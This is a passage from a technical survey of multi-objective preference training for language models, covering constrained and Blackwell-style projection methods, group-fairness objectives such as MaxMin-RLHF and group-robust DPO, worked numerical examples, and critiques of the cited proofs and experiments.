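The second theorem is about speed and covers two objectives. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the correction and g₀. Each step lowers L_w by at least η‖g₀‖²Γ(ρ), where

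Γ(ρ) = (1 + cρ) − (ℓ_wη/2)(1 + c² + 2cρ).

Clipping moves the ratio of the correction weights towards the ratio of the user's weights, which turns the correction towards g₀. In the two-parameter example with c = 0.8, ρ rises from −0.29 to 0.42. If η is below 1/ℓ_w, the guaranteed progress per step is at least as large as without clipping. It is larger unless the gradients lie on one line, one correction weight is zero, or the correction weights already equal the user's.

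Chen and colleagues call this acceleration, but they compare it only with unclipped CAGrad. Γ is largest when ρ = 1, where the correction only lengthens the ordinary gradient step. The theorem therefore measures progress on the weighted sum, not how well a method resolves conflict. Both proofs also assume gradients computed on all the data, while the algorithm uses batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give no result on how much data the method needs.

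### Experiments with RACO

The theorems don't show whether RACO finds better policies in practice, so the experiments are the main evidence for it. In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was automatically labeled more concise. The two labels were opposite in 60 percent of pairs. On 2,000 held-out pairs, RACO improved both objectives for Qwen3-4B even with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For Llama 3.1 8B with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five sets of weights, RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models.

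In a second test, automatic judges scored new summaries for quality and for faithfulness to the post. RACO again had the better curves, especially when the weights were far apart.

The results on BeaverTails, the safety dataset, were less uniform. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness before helpfulness, compared RACO's answers with those of AMoPO and of summed losses. RACO won as many as 78.9 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, and between 70 and 77 percent with the base Gemma 3 4B when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. But it won only 43.4 to 49.4 percent in six cases, two with the base Qwen model and four with the instruction-tuned Gemma model, all at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues explain that in such cases RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which GPT-5.1 does not reward under these instructions.

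The reported win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each is based on about 166 judgments. If so, the 95 percent margin of error for a win rate near 50 percent is about 8 points. All six losses and several of the narrower wins would then be within that margin of an even split.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user plans to break an annoying person's bike brakes. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the base Gemma model trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the one trained with RACO told the user not to do it. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, as intended. The best c varied by model, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models, so developers have one more setting to tune.

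### Minimum levels instead of weights

The other remedy lets developers state the outcome they want. They choose one primary objective to maximize and set a minimum bₖ for each of the others. This resembles a target set, except that the developer also says what to maximize within it:

maximize E[r₁] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[rₖ] ≥ bₖ for every other objective k.

The usual way to solve this problem gives each minimum a multiplier λₖ, which acts as a price for falling short. Training alternates between two updates:

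1. Find the best policy for the combined reward r₁ + Σ λₖrₖ, with the KL penalty.
2. Raise λₖ if objective k is below its minimum. Lower it, but never below zero, if the objective is above its minimum.

The multipliers are weights, so every step is still a linear aggregation, but the algorithm searches for the weights that give the required outcome.

The earlier responses A, B and C have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and β = 0.1. Here the developer wants as much helpfulness as possible with harmlessness of at least 0.3. When λ = 0, the policy gives A almost every time and harmlessness is about 0.001, so λ rises until it settles at about 0.91. The policy then gives A 66.2 percent of the time, B 27.5 percent and C 6.3 percent, which makes helpfulness 0.69 and harmlessness 0.30. In the earlier section,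 a developer who gave harmlessness a weight of 0.3 got harmlessness of 0.04.

### Constrained preference optimization

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* applies this idea to win rates, so it is reward-free in the stronger sense. Let Pₖ(y) be the probability that response y beats a response drawn from a fixed policy μ on objective k. In practice, μ is the policy that produced the comparison data. The method maximizes the average of P₁ minus a KL penalty and requires the average of every other Pₖ to be at least bₖ. For given multipliers, the best policy has the familiar form

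π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((P₁(y) + Σ λₖPₖ(y)) / β).

A win rate estimated from limited data may be too high, so a policy could seem to meet a minimum that it misses. The method therefore applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data to make each secondary win rate as low as possible, within a limit on how far the weights may move from their original values. It then updates the multipliers and computes the ratio π_λ/π_ref. Finally, it trains the network to imitate responses from the reference policy, weighting each response by that ratio.

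Developers rarely know which minimums are achievable, so the practical version regularly resets them to a fixed fraction of the levels an earlier version of the policy reached. It also makes that earlier version the new reference policy. This avoids a search for good minimums, but the minimums guarantee less. If the fraction is 0.9 and each new policy barely meets its minimum, a win rate of 0.60 could fall to 0.44 after three resets. Because the reference policy also changes, the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point.

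*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation that covers the same method, shows that a solution is Pareto-optimal if every minimum is high enough relative to the returns of certain other policies. The practical resetting rule does not check this condition.

The smallest model in the experiments was phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows normalized scores from public reward models, averaged over five runs, with the primary objective first. PARM steers a model with a reward model that takes the user's weights as input.

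| Objectives | MODPO | PARM | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Humorous, harmless | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 |
| Free of hallucinations, faithful | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| Preferred summary, faithful | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

The constrained method beat MODPO on every score. Its differences from PARM are no larger than the variation between runs, so at this size the two are about equal. With three objectives and the 7B Zephyr model, the constrained method scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humor (0.22 to 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.23).

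The same paper also constrained the average length of responses, which stayed within the required range. Individual responses may still be too long or too short, because the constraint applies only to the average. Likewise, a minimum for average harmlessness still allows some harmful answers.

### Constrained methods with proofs

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* leaves rigorous theory to future work. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove guarantees for a related problem, in which developers maximize a target population's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum. Their method fits a Bradley–Terry reward to each group's comparisons, so it is not reward-free in either sense.

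With high probability, the trained policy falls short of the minimum by at most ε₂ plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of multiplier updates. Here ε₂ bounds the error in the protected group's estimated reward and shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N comparisons. A more cautious version of the method raises the minimum by ε₂ and finds the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. Any policy it returns meets the true minimum with high probability. In the example above, an ε₂ of 0.05 would raise the harmlessness target from 0.30 to 0.35 and reduce helpfulness from 0.69 to about 0.64.

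The proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features, that the reference policy can give every response, and that the comparisons vary along every feature. They also assume Slater's condition, that some policy exceeds the minimum by a positive margin. Latham and Moharrami note that an absolute minimum also has the zero-point problem. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem but changes the requirement.

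Latham and Moharrami's experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt, aiming to maximize safety while gaining at least 70 percent of the available improvement in helpfulness. The average shortfall from this helpfulness target fell from 0.239 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data. However, the experiment measured the shortfall with the same fitted rewards that guided training, so the result shows that the optimization worked but not that people would find the answers helpful. The proof also provides no useful guarantee here, because its main error bound grows roughly as e^(2B), where B limits the size of the reward parameters, and the fitted value of B was about 116.

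*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PD-DPO, which maximizes reward while keeping the average cost, such as harm, at or below zero, without training separate reward models. Like MODPO's safety experiments, it trains a policy on one objective with ordinary DPO, then uses that policy's implicit reward in the loss for the other objective. In PD-DPO, the first objective is reward and the second is cost. PD-DPO also adds a way to update the multiplier λ, the weight on avoiding cost, during training.

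This requires knowing whether the current policy's cost is above zero, which comparisons cannot show. Annotators therefore also label single responses as high-cost or not, and the probability of a high-cost label is modeled as σ(cost). These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, because a response that annotators label high-cost half the time has a cost of zero.

Wei and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the excess cost shrink as 1/√K over K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data. The bound also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is so large for a language model that the bound's numerical value isn't useful. The guarantee applies to an equal mixture of the policies from all K rounds, so a developer would have to keep all of them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)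 instead seeks a guarantee for the final policy alone.

A second method by Wei and colleagues, PD-IPO, drops the Bradley–Terry model. It maximizes the probability that a response beats one from the reference policy on reward, while limiting the probability that it has a higher cost. Wei and colleagues describe PD-IPO as the first method for this general problem with guarantees from finite data.

### When the minimums cannot all be met

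Developers can easily set minimums that no policy can meet. In the earlier example with A, B and C, no policy reaches 0.6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose developers set both minimums at 0.6 and make humor the primary objective. At every step, at least one of the two constrained objectives falls short and its multiplier rises, so the multipliers grow without limit. Humor and the KL penalty then count for less and less, and the policy drifts towards an even split of A and B, which misses both minimums by 0.1.

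Slater's condition rules out minimums that cannot all be met, because it requires a single policy that exceeds all of them at once. Checking each minimum separately is therefore not enough. When the condition fails, Latham and Moharrami's basic algorithm and PD-DPO, which both cap the multiplier, could end at the cap with the requirement still unmet unless further checks are added. Latham and Moharrami's cautious version stops without returning a policy if it cannot certify one. That does not prove that the minimum is impossible, because there may be too little data. For example, a harmlessness minimum of 0.97 is possible, since always giving B scores 1, but with an ε₂ of 0.05 the algorithm would stop. The resetting rule in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* mostly avoids impossible demands by basing each minimum on what an earlier policy achieved, but the minimum then no longer represents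 what the developer wanted.

### Comparing only with a fixed policy

Constrained preference optimization and PD-IPO both measure success against a fixed policy. This puts every objective on the same scale from 0 to 1, with no arbitrary zero point. A minimum of 0.5 for harmlessness means that the trained policy must be at least as harmless as the fixed policy.

How much a win rate means depends on the comparison policy. A model that beats a very harmful one on harmlessness 60 percent of the time can still do a lot of harm. A weak comparison policy also makes good policies hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 3 points higher than the comparison response wins 95 percent of the time, and one that scores 5 points higher wins 99 percent of the time, but people comparing those two responses directly would choose the better one 88 percent of the time.

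If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking responses by their win rate against a fixed comparison response can give a different order than comparing them directly. People might choose X over the comparison response 90 percent of the time and Y over it 80 percent of the time, but still choose Y over X. A method that uses only the fixed comparison would rank X higher. If preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so a high win rate against one fixed policy doesn't guarantee a high win rate against others.

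## Reaching a non-linear goal through weighted problems

The constrained methods in the previous section maximize one primary objective. A developer may instead want to maximize the minimum across all objectives, or some other power mean. This is difficult with DPO and MODPO because they rely on a formula for the best policy that needs a reward for each response. The smaller of two expected rewards, for example, depends on the whole policy, and no reward assigned to individual responses has an average equal to it under every policy.

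The projection method of Xiong and Singh reaches a non-linear goal by solving a series of weighted problems, choosing each new set of weights based on the results so far. The idea comes from a theorem about repeated games that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956.

### Steering an average towards a set

Blackwell studied a game in which a player faces the same opponent over many rounds and receives a vector of payoffs in each. The player wants the average payoff to end up in a chosen target set. A set is approachable if the player can bring the distance between the average payoff and the set to zero, whatever the opponent does.

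By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when the player can force the expected payoff into each half-space that contains the set. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a plane when there are more than two payoffs. Whether a payoff vector lies in a half-space depends only on a weighted sum of its entries, so the theorem turns one question about vectors into many questions about weighted sums.

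The proof also supplies a strategy. The player finds the point of the target set nearest to the current average, called the projection of the average. The player then uses the direction from the average to that point as a set of weights and plays to maximize the weighted payoff. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) extended this strategy from single decisions to games with many steps, and the projection method follows that paper.

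Preference training has no opponent, because the expected rewards depend only on the policy. A target can therefore be approached exactly when some policy meets it, and developers take only the strategy from Blackwell. Without an opponent, that strategy is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimize a convex function, applied to the squared distance from the target.

### The loop

Xiong and Singh describe a policy by a vector with one value for each objective:

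Sᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL penalty is the same for every objective. The target set W contains all vectors whose power mean reaches a chosen level c. Starting from any weights, each round t has five steps:

1. Find the policy π_t that maximizes the weighted reward Σ wᵢ rᵢ minus the KL penalty.
2. Estimate its value vector, V_t = S(π_t).
3. Update the running average: V̄_t = ((t − 1) V̄_{t−1} + V_t) / t.
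4. Find the projection of V̄_t onto W.
5. Subtract V̄_t from the projection and rescale the result to add up to 1. These are the weights for the next round. If V̄_t is already in W, the target is met.

The weights are never negative, because raising any value in an acceptable vector leaves it acceptable, so the nearest acceptable point is never lower than the average on any objective. Step 4 takes little compute because it has one unknown per objective and doesn't involve the network.

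After T rounds, the method returns a mixture of all T policies, which means picking one of them at random for each response. Because the KL divergence is convex, the mixture is at least as good as the average that the loop tracks.

A short argument shows why the average reaches an attainable target. Draw the plane through the projection at right angles to the line from the average. All of W lies on the far side, and so does the value vector of any policy that meets the target. The policy from step 1 does at least as well in this direction, so its value vector is also on or beyond the plane. If d_t is the distance to W after round t, and G is the largest distance between a new vector and the projection at which the loop aimed it, then

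t² d_t² ≤ (t − 1)² d_{t−1}² + G².

If G is also at least d₁, adding this up over the rounds gives d_t ≤ G/√t, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t.

### Ten rounds of an example

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and β = 0.1. After subtracting the penalty, the highest score a policy can reach on both objectives at once is 0.476, so a target of at least 0.47 on each is only just attainable. Suppose the developer first guesses weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness.

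| Round | Weights | Values of this round's policy | Running average | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.786, 0.106 | 0.786, 0.106 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −0.107, 0.890 | 0.340, 0.498 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0.890, −0.107 | 0.523, 0.296 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | −0.107, 0.890 | 0.366, 0.445 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.81, 0.19 | 0.888, −0.091 | 0.470, 0.338 | 0.132 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | −0.107, 0.890 | 0.374, 0.430 | 0.104 |
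| 10 | 0.29, 0.71 | −0.056, 0.876 | 0.383, 0.426 | 0.097 |

After round 1, helpfulness is above 0.47 and harmlessness is 0.364 below it. The nearest acceptable point is (0.786, 0.47), so all the weight goes to harmlessness. The next policy refuses almost every time, so helpfulness falls below 0.47 and the weight shifts back to helpfulness. Once both averages are below 0.47, as after round 4, the weights are proportional to the two shortfalls. The shifts then become smaller. In rounds 10 and 11, helpfulness gets weights of 0.29 and 0.66.

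The distance does not fall in every round, and after ten rounds it is still large, at 0.097. But this is well within the guarantee, since G is about 1 in this example, so the bound at that point is 0.31.

The mixture is much closer to the target than the running average is. Together, the ten policies give A 46 percent of the time, B 51 percent and C 3 percent. The mixture's values are 0.446 and 0.489, so it misses the target by 0.024. The running average is farther off because it includes the full KL penalty of each extreme policy, which is as high as 0.108, while the mixture's own penalty is 0.030.

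No single policy in the table would work as a replacement, because each has a value of about 0.1 or less on one of the two objectives. A developer who kept only the last policy would have a model that nearly always refuses.

Equal weights would have met the target in the first round, so weighted sums can reach any balance of expected rewards that the projection method can. The projection method adds a search for suitable weights. Like a weighted sum, it doesn't make each response balanced.

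### Setting the target level

If no policy meets the target, the loop moves toward the closest attainable point. With a target of 0.6 on both objectives, it would settle at 0.476 on each, which is 0.175 from the target. Yu and colleagues call a set δ-approachable if expanding it by δ in every direction makes it approachable. This expansion doesn't change the direction from an outside point to the set, so the algorithm works unchanged and developers don't need to know δ.

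A target that is much too ambitious changes what the method optimizes, though. Suppose only A and B are available, B scores just 0.5 for harmlessness, and there is no KL penalty. A policy can then raise the lower of its two scores to at most one-third, by giving A a third of the time. The table shows the closest attainable point as the developer raises the target for both objectives.

| Target for both objectives | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
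|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The method minimizes the straight-line distance to the target set, which depends on both shortfalls, not just the larger one. As the target moves further away, the ratio of the two shortfalls approaches 1 and the weights approach 0.5 each. A developer who sets a very high target to be safe therefore ends up nearly maximizing an equally weighted sum, the rule the method was meant to replace. To maximize the minimum, the developer has to find the highest level the loop can still reach, for example by running it with several values of c.

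Training does not determine the exponent p, which has to be chosen separately. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a parallel project that builds a small portfolio of policies, chosen so that at least one is close to the best under each of a wide range of rules. People can then compare actual policies before choosing a rule.

### Replacing the reward models

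The loop as described needs a reward for every objective, but Xiong and Singh also give a version that is reward-free in the weaker sense that it uses no separate reward models.

The simplest way to see how it works is to train one policy πᵢ with DPO for each objective. Two parts of the loop then change:

- *Solving the weighted problem.* The best policy for weights wᵢ that add up to 1 is proportional to Π πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ, the product rule that MOD uses. New weights require no new training.
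- *Estimating the values.* The implicit reward β log(πᵢ / π_ref) replaces the reward model. It is correct up to a constant, which the developer fixes by supplying the known average reward of a base policy.

In the example, the helpfulness policy's implicit rewards are 0.110 for A, −0.890 for B and −0.490 for C. The differences between them are correct, but their average under the reference policy is −0.424 instead of the true 0.467. Adding 0.890 to each recovers the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4.

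If the developer supplies the wrong average, the loop can appear to meet a target it misses, and running more rounds will not reveal the mistake.

Xiong and Singh's full loss combines a DPO loss for each objective with a term that depends on the combined policy, π_w. This term lets the estimates lean in a chosen direction. Once the base policy's average reward is fixed, the highest weighted value that any policy can reach is equal to

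constant − β · E_base[log(π_w(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where E_base is the average over the base policy's responses. The loss can therefore push this value down or up without a reward model. Pushing it down gives cautious estimates and keeps the policy near responses that the base policy gives, which suits a fixed dataset. Pushing it up makes the policy try less familiar responses, which is useful when people can compare those responses in the next round.

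Two of the paper's printed formulas do not match its derivation and need correcting before the method is implemented. The first is the combined policy in the reward-free loss, which Xiong and Singh write with an extra factor of π_ref. Each πᵢ already contains the reference policy, so when the weights add up to 1, the product contains it exactly once. Suppose the reference policy gives A eight times as often as B, and both have the same weighted reward. The correct policy also gives A eight times as often as B, but the extra factor raises the ratio to 64. An appendix gives the product without the extra factor, but writes β where 1/β belongs. The extra factor makes no difference when the reference policy is uniform, as in the example, so a simple test could miss the error.

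The second is the running average. Two of the algorithms as printed add V_t in each round instead of V_t/t, although the accompanying text has the correct formula. If every round produced the same vector, the printed average would be (t + 1)/2 times too large after t rounds. A policy with a value of only 0.2 on each objective would appear to pass the target of 0.47 in round 4. The loop in Yu and colleagues computes the average correctly.

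### Several groups with different targets

Groups that weigh the same objectives differently, or use different exponents, have different target sets. Xiong and Singh consider two goals for a single policy that serves all the groups.

The first is consensus, in which the policy has to satisfy every group. The target is the intersection of the groups' sets. An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the same loop applies.

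The groups' targets, like the minimum levels in the previous section, may be easy to meet separately but impossible to meet together, as when group 1 wants helpfulness of at least 0.6 and group 2 wants harmlessness of at least 0.6. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) likewise proves that in games against an opponent, several sets can each be approachable even though no strategy approaches all of them at once.

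The second goal allows for such conflicts by adding up how far the policy is from each group's set. Economists use the word "malfare" for a measure of how badly off people are, and here a group's malfare is its distance dₙ. The policy minimizes

(Σ ζₙ dₙ^q)^(1/q), with q at least 1,

where ζₙ is the weight of group n. A larger q puts more emphasis on the group that is furthest from its target. The table compares the two goals for the groups above, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and no KL penalty.

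| Goal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Group 1's distance | Group 2's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Malfare, q = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Malfare, q = 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With q = 1, the larger group gets everything it asked for and the whole shortfall falls on the smaller group, while q = 2 splits the shortfall unequally between them. Consensus ignores the groups' weights, so a group of ten people has as much influence as a group of ten thousand. Any policy that satisfies every group meets both goals.

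The malfare goal changes only how the loop picks its direction. Each group has a direction from the running average to its set, and the direction that lowers total malfare fastest is a weighted combination of these. When q is above 1, groups further from their sets get more weight.

### Guarantees for fixed and growing data

Xiong and Singh prove guarantees for two settings. In the offline setting, developers have M comparisons and cannot collect more. With high probability, the returned mixture is further from the target set than the best possible policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

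1/√M + 1/√T.

The first term comes from limited data and the second from stopping after T rounds. Extra rounds require only more computation, but they cannot reduce the first term. Halving the first term takes four times as many comparisons.

In the online setting, developers collect new comparisons in each round, so T counts both data and computation. For a single target set, including the intersection used for consensus, the excess distance shrinks as 1/√T. For the malfare goal, the rate is T^(−1/(2q)). With q = 1 this is again 1/√T, but with q = 2 it is T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. The rate is slower for q = 2 because the root in the malfare formula magnifies small errors, as the geometric mean does.

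The proofs need several assumptions:

- *Linear rewards.* Each objective's reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. Developers know the features and only have to learn the weights on them.
- *Coverage.* In the offline setting, the comparisons have to cover the kinds of responses that the best policy gives.
- *A known zero point.* The developer knows the base policy's average reward on every objective.
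- *Informative gaps.* If the method also learns the groups' weights, it needs the minimum reward gaps described earlier.

The constants are another limitation. A lemma in the proofs contains the factor exp(4B/β), where B limits the size of the rewards. (The lemma as stated has exp(4/β), which is right only when B = 1, but its proof gives exp(4B/β).) With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. A developer can use a bound with a factor this large to see how the error falls as data accumulate, but not to work out how many comparisons would be enough. Weakening the KL penalty by halving β to 0.05 would square the factor.

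### The experiments

Xiong and Singh tested a version that differs from the reward-free algorithm in several ways. They used PPO to train one policy for each of three existing reward models, which covered helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They then used MOD to combine the policies and ran seven rounds of the loop, with 100 samples for estimating rewards. They also averaged the directions from successive rounds instead of the reward vectors, a change that the convergence proof does not cover.

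The experiments therefore test whether changing the weights from round to round works with already trained policies. They do not test whether DPO-style losses can replace reward models, or whether the optimistic and cautious terms help.

The main advantage of this design is that it needs little further training once the policies for the individual objectives exist. Xiong and Singh call it "nearly training-free". A developer who changes p, the weights or the target level can reuse the same three policies, while a method that trains on the combined reward has to repeat the training. As with MOD in general, generating answers is slower.

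The projection method did not always score best. Its clearest loss was on harmlessness and humor, where the goal was to raise the lower of the two rewards. It reached a minimum of 1.097, while MaxMin-RLHF, which trains directly for the worst-served group and is described in the next section, reached 1.146. In the tests with several groups, a variant of MaxMin-RLHF also scored better in some cases.

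A difference of 0.049 is hard to interpret because the zero point of each reward is arbitrary, so the difference cannot be turned into a meaningful percentage. Sampling error inside the loop could also affect the weights. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, an average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.1, about twice the difference between the two methods. When the rewards are nearly balanced, errors of that size could easily move the weights in the wrong direction, although later rounds can partly correct this. The scores also come from reward models, so they do not show whether people would find the answers better balanced.

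A method that trains directly for the minimum can do better on that measure because the projection method can only combine policies that each learned a single objective, and MOD combines them one token at a time, which is an approximation. The projection method's reduced training is more likely to justify a slightly lower minimum if the developer expects to change the goal often.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to neural networks

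Paxton (2026) points out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that Blackwell's theorem assumes a convex target set and an exact best response in each round, while preference training uses a neural network and learned reward estimates. Paxton lists guarantees for this case as an open problem.

Paxton describes the target set as the Pareto frontier, which need not be convex, but the set that Xiong and Singh use is convex, so it is not an obstacle here. The mixture of policies is not an obstacle either, because with MOD a developer only has to store one set of weights for each round and pick one at random before each response.

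The first two steps of the loop are the difficult ones, because training may stop at a policy that is not the best for the current weights. Its value vector may then fall short of the plane on which the proof relies. Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show the effect of such errors in a related problem, controlling heating and ventilation as weather and occupancy change. They measure how far each round falls short of Blackwell's condition, and prove that the final distance to the target is at most the shortfall that persists in the long run. For example, if every round falls short by at most 0.02, the average ends up within 0.02 of the target.

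This is reassuring because the errors do not build up from round to round. To apply the result to a language model, however, a developer would need to know how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the current weights, which requires knowing how well that best policy would have done. Misra and colleagues trace the shortfall to several sources, including imperfect training and a class of policies too limited to contain the best one, both of which could affect a language model.

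Errors in the learned rewards are harder to detect because the loop brings the estimated values to the target without access to the true ones. If a reward model overrates the harmlessness of vague answers, the loop will use them as an easy way to raise the estimated harmlessness average, and more rounds will make it rely on them more. The offline theorem bounds this error under assumptions about linear rewards and coverage. A neural network learns its own features during training, so this bound no longer applies.

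## Protecting the worst-served group

The projection method can raise the lowest of several rewards by combining existing policies. Other methods train a policy directly for the group it serves worst. One reason to use them is that a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can serve a minority poorly.

### What a single reward costs each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts a lower bound on this loss. Let F_u(π) be group u's expected reward under policy π minus the KL penalty, and let π_u be the policy that maximizes F_u. The group's alignment gap is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π), the amount it loses by getting π instead of π_u.

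The proof has two steps. A reward fitted to pooled choices reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, so it misrepresents any group that differs from the average. A policy trained on that reward then differs from the policy the group would have chosen. If group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons, the theorem states that its gap is at least

(λ / (64β²L)) · ε(1 − η_u) / D².

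With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. With more, ε measures how much further group u is from some group j than any other group is, and it must be positive. The theorem also assumes that:

- each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that is linear in known features of size at most D;
- the features vary in every direction, which λ measures;
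- every policy gives every response at least some minimum probability, which determines L;
- the data are unlimited, and one reward can reproduce the pooled choice rates exactly.

The last assumption rarely holds, because an average of several Bradley–Terry models is usually not a Bradley–Terry model. The printed bound is also too large, because the proof squares the distance between the two rewards' parameters but mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η_u) unsquared.

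The conclusion still holds despite these problems because the gap can be calculated exactly. By the derivation of DPO, a group's penalized reward equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_u), where π_u is the group's own best policy. The gap is therefore β · KL(π ‖ π_u), which is positive whenever π differs from π_u.

Suppose that 80 percent of annotators belong to a majority that chooses R1 over R2 in 90 percent of comparisons. The rest belong to a minority that chooses R1 in only 10 percent. The pooled rate is 74 percent. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the gaps are as follows.

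| Policy | Share of R1 | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one pooled reward | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sees the user's group | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0 |

Under the pooled reward, the minority's gap is 11 times the majority's. The even split also leaves both groups with a gap, because no policy that treats them alike can bring both gaps to zero. Learning a separate reward for each group lets developers decide how to divide the gap between the groups, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Here, the fairer, even split raises the average gap from 0.31 to 0.51.

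### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the lowest expected reward of any group, minus the KL penalty. It works as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, refit each model to its annotators, and repeat until the groups settle. Developers can skip this step if they already know the groups.
2. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
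3. Take a PPO step that raises the lowest of these rewards, and return to step 2.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing annotators who wanted answers suited either to an elementary school student or to a PhD student. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. When the elementary school group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 percent for that group and 42 percent for the PhD group, which is worse than guessing.

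The next table shows how often the trained policies beat the original model, according to GPT-4.

| Training | Elementary | PhD | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and its advantage there is much smaller. The test had only 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each once, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 14 points, larger than any difference between the first two rows. The "friendly" and "unfriendly" standards also conflicted less than their names suggest. If they were exact opposites, a policy's two win rates would add up to 100 percent, but MaxMin-RLHF's add up to 113.

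### Group-robust DPO

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group and a reinforcement learning run. Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust DPO needs neither, so it is reward-free in the weaker sense. The method attaches the group's identity to the prompt, written x_g, and minimizes the largest of the groups' DPO losses:

min over π, max over α, of Σ α_g L_DPO(π; D_g).

Here D_g is the data from group g, and the weights α_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. For a fixed policy, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the formula equals the worst group's loss. It also makes training a game where one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights.

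Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm updates both a little at a time. N is the total number of comparisons, and N_g is the number from group g.

1. Draw a comparison at random from all the data, so that group g comes up with probability N_g/N.
2. Compute its DPO loss ℓ under the current policy.
3. Multiply that group's weight α_g by exp(η_α · ℓ · N/N_g), where η_α is a step size.
4. Rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
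5. Take a gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by α_g · N/N_g. If the parameters leave their permitted range, move them back to the nearest point inside it.
6. Repeat for T steps.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth as often, but each of its comparisons counts ten times as much. Because step 3 multiplies the weights, they depend on each group's accumulated loss and not just its latest one. (The paper sometimes prints the DPO loss without its minus sign. Implemented that way, step 3 would take weight away from the groups doing worst.)

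### The equilibrium and the convergence rate

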